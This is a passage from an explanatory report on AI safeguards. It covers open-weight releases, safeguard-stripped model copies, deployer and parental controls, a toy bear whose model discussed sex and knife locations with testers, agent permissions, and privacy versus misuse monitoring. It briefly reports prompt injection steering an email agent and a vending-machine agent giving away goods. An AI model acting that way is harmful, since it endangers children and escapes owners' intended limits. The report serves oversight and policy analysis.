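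The most likely explanation is that exploiting software flaws depends largely on general skill at reading code, running tools and persisting through errors. The main obstacle in the gpt-oss tests was a lack of this skill, which a year of progress did much to correct. Removing hacking material from the training data doesn't remove the skill, because a coding model has to learn to program. Filtering will therefore help least where a dangerous ability depends on a useful one. It may work better in biology, because much of the danger there comes from specific facts.

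Moonshot's result is only a partial test of filtering, because the company started from K3, which had already finished pretraining and retained anything it had learned about security. *Deep Ignorance* filtered from the start of pretraining. Moonshot also measured the model as published, not after someone had fine-tuned it. The same underlying model reached 90.5% with security training, so 81% is closer to the minimum a skilled modifier could obtain than to the maximum.

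A provider with doubts about a model can delay publishing its weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API from 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights on Hugging Face on 5 November. In between, the company could watch how people used the model and still change it, though less than two weeks is only long enough to catch faults that appear quickly.

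### Reasons to publish anyway

Published weights protect privacy better than any contract can, because a school that runs the model itself sends the provider no data to leak, train on or hand to a court. The school must then secure its own records, which it may do badly. This privacy argument supports publishing capable models in general, but it doesn't depend on their having the most dangerous abilities. A homework assistant, for example, doesn't have to be able to exploit flaws in Linux.

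Published weights also let outsiders examine a model without asking permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier, and *TamperBench* depended on the same kind of access. Outsiders test hosted models too, but the provider usually chooses the testers and what they may see. An objection to publishing weights is that a fault remains in every copy whose owner ignores reports of it.

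A third benefit is independence from the supplier. When US export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market, its customers had to wait. A company with its own copy of a model does not face that risk, and no supplier can raise the price or retire the version its product depends on. AISI worries about this same permanence, and nobody has found a way to limit it to honest users.

Maier reports that Moonshot believes open access helps defenders check old code that rarely gets a security review, and that such abilities should spread gradually. The company accepts that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. It defends K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it is weaker than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months.

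That comparison leaves out the safeguards around the proprietary models. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, rarely built working exploits under ordinary safeguards but nearly always did under the setting for verified defenders. An anonymous attacker can therefore use far less than the full ability of a guarded model, but all of a published model's. A fair comparison would measure what someone who has passed no checks can do with each model.

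Publishers also argue that similar models are already available. This is true of K3.1 Pro, since DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Wallace and colleagues, who relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, warned that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. A limit on absolute ability would prevent that, but it would bind only the companies that accepted it.

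The balance therefore depends on the ability. For specialised biology, a developer that filters its training data from the start can publish a useful model that lacks much of the dangerous knowledge. For hacking, the K3.1 Pro figures suggest that filtering leaves most of the ability in place, so the developer mainly has to decide whether and when to publish.

### Hosting sites and ready-made copies

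Most people get open-weight models from a few websites or through companies that run them as a service. These intermediaries can restore some of the control the provider gave up.

A company that runs an open-weight model for others has almost every power of a hosted provider. It can filter requests, ban accounts, keep logs and replace the model. It will also serve much of the demand for the largest models, because few users have the hardware to run them. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a school computer. Under CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component, this company should answer for the filters, because the original provider cannot install anything on the company's machines. The provider may have some influence through its licence. According to TechInformed, the Kimi K3 licence requires certain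 businesses that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Moonshot could make filters a condition of that agreement. The requirement does not cover a company's internal use.

A site such as Hugging Face has less control, because it handles files and usually doesn't see the requests people send to a model. It can remove a model, or make people register and apply before they download it, as it already does for the biology dataset behind *Deep Ignorance*. It can count downloads but not how many people use the model, because one download may serve a single student or a business with a million customers.

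Sites that host models matter most for copies altered by someone other than the developer. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have been fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal from the US military academy at West Point, described a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism that found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on altered text models.

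The person who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the copy bears the most direct responsibility, and under the EU AI Act a large enough change can make that person a provider. But that person may be anonymous, and the original provider may not know the copy exists. The operators of a site that lists the copy can read its description, which often advertises the missing safeguards, and take it down the same day. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or that are listed on sites with less careful operators, but anyone who wants an unguarded model must then look harder for one or have the skill to make it.

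## Safety settings handed to deployers, parents and users

AI providers hand some of the controls to other people. The homework company can write instructions and adjust filters, a parent can sometimes set hours of use, and a person using an AI agent can approve or refuse its actions. They usually know the situation better than the provider does, but many of them never change the settings, so the choice of defaults matters a great deal.

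| Control | Usual default | Who can change it | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Blank on an API | Deployer | Refusals the provider trained into the model |
| Content filter | On or off, depending on the provider | Deployer, sometimes only with the provider's approval | Blocks on the gravest material, such as sexual abuse of children |
| End-user identifier | Not sent | Deployer | The provider's power to suspend the whole account |
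| Parental controls | Off until a parent sets them up | Parent; a teenager can sometimes disconnect | The provider's general refusals |
| Age estimation | Varies by product | Provider or deployer; a user can sometimes prove an adult age | The provider's minimum age |
| Approval steps for agents | Agent asks before actions with real consequences | User, or an employer's administrator | Actions the provider blocks outright |

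### System prompts, filters and identifiers

The system prompt is the easiest of these controls to apply. The homework company might tell the model to discuss only schoolwork, to assume the reader is twelve, and to refer any mention of self-harm to a named adult. Providers train their models to give these instructions more weight than the pupil's, but a persistent pupil can sometimes persuade the model to ignore them.

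Providers also train their models to refuse some deployer instructions. Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude let a deployer restrict the model to one subject or loosen some of its defaults, but not make it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or withhold basic safety information when a life is at risk. OpenAI ranks its own rules above the deployer's, and the deployer's above the user's. No deployer, parent or user has permission to lift these limits, but a model follows them only as reliably as it has been trained to.

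Content filters work outside the model, and providers set them differently. In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft described filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud. They were on by default at a medium setting. Customers could tighten or loosen them but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Google's filters for its Gemini API covered similar categories but were off by default for newer models. Developers could not turn off Google's separate block on material that endangers children.

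OpenAI monitors its own servers and gives developers tools for detecting harmful content. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a toy safety report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, could not establish whether developers have to use those tools (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

Microsoft's arrangement is safer with a careless deployer, because the filter stays on if the deployer does nothing. Google's arrangement suits developers with good reason to discuss sex or violence, such as clinics or publishers of history lessons, who would otherwise have harmless answers blocked. Requiring approval delays those developers somewhat, but it lets the provider learn who is running without filters and ask why.

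The end-user identifier is a code that the deployer attaches to each request so that the provider can block one pupil without suspending the whole app. The code can be scrambled so that the provider need not learn the pupil's name, but it still lets the provider link one child's conversations over months, which reduces the child's privacy. The identifier works only if the deployer assigns codes honestly, since an app could send the same code for everybody.

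Users have few ways to alert the provider directly. The Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* reviewed the policies of six large developers and found that none had made the changes the think tank had recommended six months earlier, which included a way for end users to report problems. A pupil who gets a disturbing answer can complain to the app company, but that company may have set the filter badly itself.

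### Parental controls and age checks

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent and a teenager link their accounts, and the parent can then set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice and image generation. The teenager has to accept the link and can later end it, but OpenAI then tells the parent. These settings apply only in ChatGPT, so they don't protect a pupil who uses the same model through the homework app unless the app company builds its own controls.

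Few parents use such controls where they exist. The best figures come from social media. Snap's chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. Some parents may not know that a control exists, and others may have a child who refuses the link. Indifference is probably not the main reason. In a poll on AI toys by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology, 79% of parents were concerned about difficulty setting limits.

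Some controls also fail when parents do use them. Murray and colleagues set the user's age to 5 on Miko 3, a small robot, and it still told them where to look for matches. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests a year later, when a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while its "Minor Mode" was on. Ropet says this mode prevents new photos, so a parent who had switched it on would have had no reason to keep checking.

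Age estimation removes the need for a parent to act. A service can ask for a date of birth, but a child can give a false one. It can instead infer age from how someone writes and when they are online, as OpenAI began to do for ChatGPT accounts in January 2026, or estimate it from a photograph of their face. NIST tested six face-based programs in 2024 and reported that the average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1. An error of that size could easily classify a 16-year-old as an adult. Error rates were almost always higher for women and girls.

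Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, and that its age check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It flags 90 minors and 45 adults, so two-thirds of its flags are correct, but the 10 minors it misses get the adult version. A classifier for weapons requests would have a far lower share of correct flags, because would-be weapon makers are rare and minors are common. The service can reasonably treat every flagged user as a child and let adults prove their age, though they may have to hand over a face scan or an identity document.

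The maker of a talking teddy bear doesn't need to check whether users are children, because it knows that children will talk to the toy. But the company that provides the toy's AI model knows this only if someone tells it.

### FoloToy's Kumma bear

Kumma is a $99 stuffed bear with a microphone and a speaker, sold by Singapore-based FoloToy. It sends a child's words over the internet to a language model and speaks the answer. When PIRG bought one in 2025, the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and the owner could choose other models on a web page. The bear had no age setting, and FoloToy gave no age range for it.

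Murray and colleagues bought four AI toys, one of which could not stay online long enough to test. Kumma, a toy bear, told the researchers in its default setting where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. When they switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match. In short conversations about sex or drugs, the bear tended to give some information and then change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sexual practices in detail, asked about the user's own preferences and brought up explicit subjects that the researchers had not mentioned.

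The tests don't show how often a child would hear any of this. Murray and colleagues present a sample of answers, which varied between attempts, and they acknowledge that a child is unlikely to ask their questions. But that is less reassuring because the bear tends to escalate by itself, so a child would need to introduce only one unsuitable word.

The other two toys did better. Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's Grok), stayed within its limits even in long conversations. Its privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so it may well have used a model from the same provider. Miko 3 usually didn't retain one exchange into the next, which made it a duller companion but also made conversations less likely to drift. These comparisons suggest that a toy's safety depended a lot on what its maker built around the model.

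PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had cut off FoloToy for violating its policies. FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but according to Futurism it then suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit. The audit took a week, and by 27 November Kumma was on sale again at the same price. Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025) reports that FoloToy stated on its website that the bear now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

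It is unclear which model the bear used after that. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 in Kumma's model menu and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither company replied when he asked. *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, also by Landymore, reports that OpenAI told PIRG in March 2026 that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have, opened an account under another name, or bought access through an intermediary, and parents had no way to tell.

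### Who could have prevented it

Before the first bear shipped, OpenAI could have asked FoloToy what it was building. When PIRG later tested how providers sign up developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. A dishonest developer would lie on the form, but honest answers would still give the provider a list of children's products to test.

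FoloToy could have prevented the failure most directly. It chose a general-purpose model for a toy, wrote the instructions, and offered a choice of models that behaved differently. It could have blocked sexual subjects, shortened the bear's memory or tested hour-long conversations before selling the toy. OpenAI had said publicly in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI shares the blame for that weakness because only it could retrain the model.

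Once the bears were in use, OpenAI could have noticed the conversations on its servers. It says it monitors for harm to minors, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings. One likely reason is that a frank answer about sex can be acceptable for an adult, and the text may not show that a teddy bear will read it aloud. Not asking at sign-up whether the product was for children therefore weakened the monitoring too, because OpenAI could have applied much stricter classifiers to an account marked as a children's product.

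Parents could do the least. They could listen in, take the bear away or choose a different model from the menu, but one of the other models explained how to light a match.

After the suspension, FoloToy alone decided whether its Kumma bear came back and in what form. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes stricter content rules in a control layer that runs on the company's servers and that end users cannot modify. PIRG retested the bear and called it "better behaved". In PIRG's tests of November 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. FoloToy had changed both the model and the rules around it, so the tests can't show which change helped more. But they do show that a small company could fix the problem, which FoloToy had a strong reason to do once the story was in the news.

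Publicity didn't get every toy maker to fix its product. Alilo, whose plastic bunny is marketed for children as young as 3, promised a rigorous review after PIRG tested the bunny in 2025. A year later the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find bleach and knives. A stuffed panda from GoLabs failed in the same ways. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

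OpenAI says its rules on minors bind every developer who uses its API. This division of work is reasonable, because a toy maker can fit a product to a five-year-old and a model provider can't do that for every product at once. But OpenAI bars children under 13 from its own chatbot because it judged the risk too high, while leaving the same risk to companies it barely checks. A provider that spent a few minutes testing each product that developers declare is for children could claim much more credibly that it had done its part.

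### California's chatbot and toy laws

California has turned some optional settings into legal duties. Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to operators of companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and behave in human-like ways. A plain homework app would probably not be covered.

Operators must monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and take steps to prevent self-harm (CalMatters, 2025). They must also disclose that the user is talking to AI. PYMNTS's *California Tops States for AI and Social Platforms Accountability Rules* adds that operators must remind minors to take a break at least every three hours and restrict explicit material for them, and that annual reports on safety protocols begin in 2027. People harmed by a violation can sue.

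These duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. For ChatGPT that is OpenAI, and for Kumma it would be FoloToy. The company that supplies the model has no separate duty under the law. The rule on explicit material covers only sexual images and statements that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so a toy bear with no screen might not break it by explaining sexual practices to a child.

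The protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. A separate law, AB 1043, should make it harder for operators to claim they didn't know from 2027. It requires device makers such as Apple and Google to collect an age when someone sets up an account and pass an age range to apps. The account holder doesn't have to prove the age, so the accuracy of the age range depends on what the parent enters.

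Child-safety groups had wanted a stricter law, AB 1064, which would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of specified kinds of harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), his reason was that such broad prohibitions might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots. The objection has merit because no provider can show that a language model is incapable of a harmful answer.

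In 2026 California went further with a package of laws that Newsom signed on 10 September (Wiener, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, 2026). The package includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). SB 867, which the bill tracker GovBuddy lists as signed (*SB 867*, 2026), bans the manufacture and sale of toys for children under 16 that contain companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. The four-year pause is meant to give lawmakers time to write safety standards.

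The ban will remove both the Alilo bunny and the repaired Kumma. That is a real loss if the repaired toys are harmless, but the worry extends beyond what content filters can fix. Miko 3 told researchers that it would feel "very sad" if they left. Nobody has followed children as they grow up with such a companion, and changing the filter settings would not address that concern.

Enforcement may depend on the age ranges that sellers list. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 155 child-safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range as 16 to 18. If sellers can avoid the ban by changing the listed age range, the law will mostly stop sellers who label their toys honestly.

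### Permissions for agents

An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which may include sending messages, making payments or recruiting other agents. If the school gives an agent access to its email and asks it to arrange a parents' evening, the agent might write to thirty families, book a hall and pay a deposit.

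The usual safeguard is for an AI agent to ask the user before any step with real consequences. At its launch in July 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked users to confirm purchases. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers, whatever the user said. Many agents also let users approve a class of actions in advance. An employer's administrator can often limit these choices for staff.

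When users approve an AI's actions, they take on the decision and much of the blame. Reed and colleagues note that when an AI only recommends an action, the law treats the human as the decision-maker. They see a clear risk that people will stop using their own judgement and rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. They think the organisation must counter this through training and procedures.

Suppose the school secretary gets 40 approval requests a day, and one in 500 is a mistake. A bad request then arrives about once every twelve or thirteen working days, after hundreds of good ones, and the secretary could easily miss it. Reading each request carefully would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

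Many users stop approving an agent's actions altogether. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had apparently replaced approving with watching. Watching may be the better check for someone who understands the work, but it is less likely to help someone who doesn't, such as a secretary.

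The secretary also doesn't know enough to decide well. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, and users, who know their own purposes, may never hear of those failures. The secretary can see that an email is going to the wrong family, but the screen doesn't show that the agent wrote it because someone had planted an instruction in an incoming message.

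Limiting what the agent can do is often safer than asking about everything it does. The school could let it write drafts but not send them, or require a second signature for spending above £50. Such limits work even when nobody is paying attention. They also reduce the number of permission requests, so people are more likely to check the rest properly. In 2025 Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to set folders and network connections cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.

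Having a second AI supervise the first is a weaker safeguard than limiting what the first can do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic then improved the models and added another agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending cap and a ban on free goods would have prevented most of that.

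Deployers need to know how an agent behaves in tests to set sensible limits, but developers publish little about this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Some developers may test thoroughly and keep the results private, but a school would still have to choose a spending cap without knowing how often the agent buys the wrong thing.

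## Privacy controls over conversations and personal data

Deployers and users also get settings that control what happens to the text they enter. Suppose a doctor at a small clinic pastes a patient's letter into an AI tool and asks for a plain-English summary. The letter gives a name, a diagnosis and an employer. The type of account the doctor used mostly determines who can read the letter afterwards and for how long.

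### From sending to deletion

The letter is encrypted in transit, but the model has to process it as unencrypted text on a server. The clinic can sometimes choose where that server is. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, which explains how the company handles API requests, eligible customers can store data in any of ten regions. OpenAI promises to process requests within the region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British clinic's letters could therefore be stored in Britain but summarised in another country.

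Confidential computing protects text while the model works on it. The processor keeps its memory encrypted and gives the customer's software cryptographic proof of which program is running, so the people who operate the machine can't easily read the text. Only the company that runs the servers can offer this. The protection is stronger against a curious employee than against someone who can open up the machine. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from such processors with equipment costing under $1,000.

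Classifiers then check the letter and the summary, and no privacy setting turns these checks off. A flag can greatly extend how long Anthropic keeps the text. If its systems flag a chat as a violation of its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. The classifiers could mistakenly flag a letter about an overdose.

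How long an unflagged chat is stored depends on the account. On a personal ChatGPT plan, a chat stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for erasure within 30 days. A temporary chat never enters the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* also warns that deleting a chat doesn't delete a file saved separately, so a letter the doctor uploaded as a document could remain after the chat about it is deleted.

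People may read some of what the provider stores. OpenAI lets a limited number of employees and contractors open consumer chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Opting out of training rules out only the last use, improving models.

Both companies train on personal accounts' chats unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic used to ask for permission first, but it switched to an opt-out in September 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Even when users opt out, Anthropic still uses flagged chats to improve its detection of harmful content and to do safety research, according to a May policy quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms.

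| Product | Trains on chats by default | How long the provider normally keeps them | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | User |
| Claude, personal plans | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in de-identified form if training is on | User |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | For a period the customer sets; deleted chats go within 30 days | Customer's administrator |
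| Claude for Work | No | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Customer |
| OpenAI API | No | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; some features store data for longer | Customer; zero retention needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | No | Up to 30 days; some features store data for longer | Customer; zero retention needs Anthropic's approval and normally excludes its strongest models |

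Under its 2025 consumer terms, Google kept human-reviewed Gemini chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

Zero data retention, under which the provider stores no requests or answers after processing them, is the strongest setting available for a hosted model. But it doesn't cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that the API still accepts requests for these features and applies each feature's own retention period. American clinics can choose a different arrangement by signing a business associate agreement, the contract that the US health-privacy law HIPAA requires of companies that handle patient records. Anthropic may then store some data under tighter security, but its API rejects requests for most features the arrangement doesn't cover, and the clinic's administrator can't switch the arrangement off.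 This is probably safer for a small clinic, because it doesn't depend on every programmer having read a long table of exceptions.

### Controller and processor

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns different duties to controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. A company's role depends more on what it does than on what its contract calls it, so a processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

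When the clinic uses a hosted model through a business account, the clinic is the controller. It needs a legal ground for sending the letter, must tell patients what it does with their data, and must sign a contract that binds the processor. The processor is usually the model provider. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages, however, Anthropic names the cloud company as the processor, so a clinic that buys Claude through either one needs that contract with Amazon or Google.

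Abuse monitoring doesn't fit this division well. A provider that keeps flagged text for two years to enforce its own rules is pursuing a purpose the clinic did not choose. That seems to make the provider a controller, which would need its own legal basis for keeping the text. Keeping health data is harder to justify, because the GDPR forbids its use unless one of a short list of exemptions applies.

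If the provider trains on the letters, it is a controller for the training. The clinic must also justify sharing them, and would probably need each patient's explicit consent. A doctor who uses a personal account with training left on can create this situation without the clinic having decided to allow it. On such an account, the provider isn't the clinic's processor. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* names the company's Irish subsidiary as the controller for European users.

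If the clinic runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it remains the controller for the letters and needs no processor, unless it rents the servers or lets a maintenance firm see the data. The model's developer receives none of the data. But the developer was the controller for any personal data it used in training, and problems with that training may also affect the clinic.

### What a deployer must check about a model's origins

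Models can sometimes reproduce text about real people from their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this problem in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from it or that ordinary questions would draw such data out, even by accident. Regulators judge this case by case, considering every method someone is reasonably likely to use.

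The Board expects a company to make an appropriate assessment before deploying another developer's model if that developer trained it unlawfully and it still contains personal data. The assessment should cover where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found that the developer broke the law. It should be more detailed where the deployment poses greater risks to the people in the training data. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not by itself make the deployer's later use unlawful.

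For the clinic, this mostly means reading what the developer has published about its training data, searching for rulings against the developer, and keeping a record of both. A clinic can do this in an afternoon, but the check is weak because the clinic can't inspect the training text, and a developer with undiscovered violations will pass.

Under later guidance, whether the GDPR applies depends more on who holds the model. The French regulator, the CNIL, advised in 2025 that a product built on a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR with respect to the model's contents if its maker can show that filters and access limits make extracting personal data very unlikely. This helps a clinic that uses a hosted product more than one that has downloaded the weights and could remove the filters. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for a party that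 can identify the people behind them but not for a recipient that can't.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar test into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, would also confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and run AI. In February 2026, the Board and the EU institutions' privacy regulator urged lawmakers to drop the change to the definition of personal data. The reform is still pending, so it has not changed what a deployer must check. If lawmakers adopt it as proposed, the clinic could argue more easily that it holds no personal data in the model's weights, but its duties when handling its patients' letters would stay much the same.

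### What deletion leaves in the model

A provider can erase a chat from a database because the database records where the chat is stored, but a model trained on that chat has no such record. Training on a document slightly changes billions of parameters, which also hold everything else the model has learned. Anthropic tells users that it won't train future models on chats they delete, but that the data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already under way.

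Most training documents probably leave no recoverable text in a model, but some do. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 passages of training text word for word from ChatGPT for about $200. Some contained real people's contact details. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so a phone number on a hundred web pages is at greater risk than a letter that appears once.

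Filtering the output is the quickest remedy. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. The filter protected Hood from more false statements, but it also blocked answers about every other Brian Hood. It did not change the model itself and, like other filters, it works reliably only on a hosted model.

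Retraining the model from scratch without the letter does remove it. But if a training run takes three months and erasure requests arrive every day, the provider can't retrain for each one. In practice it can only omit the deleted material from its next model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data into portions and training a separate model on each, so that an erasure would require retraining only one of them. Splitting the data tends to make the combined system less accurate, and developers of large language models have generally not adopted the idea.

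Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developer adjusts the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text, but the model may still contain that text in a form that is harder to extract. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's general ability. On average, the models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after quantization, a routine form of compression used to run models on smaller computers. Unlearning before release is therefore poor protection for an open-weight model, because users can compress it themselves.

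The European Board's opinion recognises that regulators may order a developer to erase an entire model that was trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) similarly made the photo-app company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures in 2021. Such an order punishes the developer but also takes the product away from every customer. The clinic's most dependable control is still to keep the letter out of training.

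### Privacy against misuse detection

Keeping no records protects patients' privacy, but it also hides misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. To connect those requests, a monitor needs the text of the requests and answers, the times, and a way to link the accounts that sent them. If the tool is an agent, the monitor also needs a record of what the agent did.

A provider can detect some misuse without storing the text of requests, by counting how many a classifier flags for each customer. Suppose the classifier flags one in 1,000 ordinary requests, and one in 20 from a person who is disguising a harmful project. After 200 requests, an ordinary customer will have 0.2 flags on average and the disguised project will have 10. But a hospital's poisons unit would also collect flags quickly, and nobody at the provider could read the requests to tell it apart from the harmful project.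 The provider also could not search last month's traffic after learning about a new kind of attack.

Since 9 June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, on every platform that offers them. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives repeated probing of safeguards, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may show up only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they can't alter records each time they do.

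Monitoring can also protect the customer's data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen customer credentials. If someone stole the clinic's account key, a provider that could compare this week's requests with last week's would be better able to notice.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms still found the rule hard to accept, and OpenAI saw a chance to offer an alternative. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the text stays in storage that the customer controls and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. OpenAI receives only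 the category and severity of an alert. The customer can investigate with its own records and decide whether to show OpenAI the text.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. It, too, lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, and it sends flags directly to the customer's staff. While Anthropic introduces the system in phases, it is offering some customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models for internal business use. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that the company can withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

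Both designs keep conversations away from the provider's employees while preserving much of the pattern detection. But someone still has to store the text, so "zero" is a loose description. The clinic now has to secure a store of sensitive conversations, which a court can order it to produce. The designs also rely on customers to investigate themselves. That should work well against a stolen login or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch both. If the customer is misusing the model, the provider has to decide whether to suspend the customer based only on a category and a severity score. An attacker who spreads a project across several companies' accounts may also be harder to spot when each company's records are stored separately.

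The providers can still keep some content from customers who have zero-retention agreements. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, after written notice, to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read flagged content. It keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse whatever the customer's settings, because US law requires it to report such material. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years even under an ordinary zero-retention agreement. These exceptions are defensible, but a clinic that tells patients their words are never stored would be promising more than its provider does.

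Zero retention also shifts some of the monitoring to the deployer. OpenAI makes customers who choose zero retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. To do this, a clinic will probably need its own logs of what its staff ask. A large bank already has people who review such logs, but a clinic with six employees may not, which would leave neither the clinic nor OpenAI monitoring what staff ask.

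People with personal ChatGPT accounts can't buy zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that it never applied to consumer plans and that the new system doesn't either. Someone who describes their illness to ChatGPT on a personal account therefore has weaker privacy protection than a bank that discusses its accounts under zero retention.

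Providers can look for misuse by analysing conversations in bulk, which exposes less of what each user wrote. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, then groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few users. Analysts normally read descriptions of the groups instead of the chats. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single chat broke the rules.

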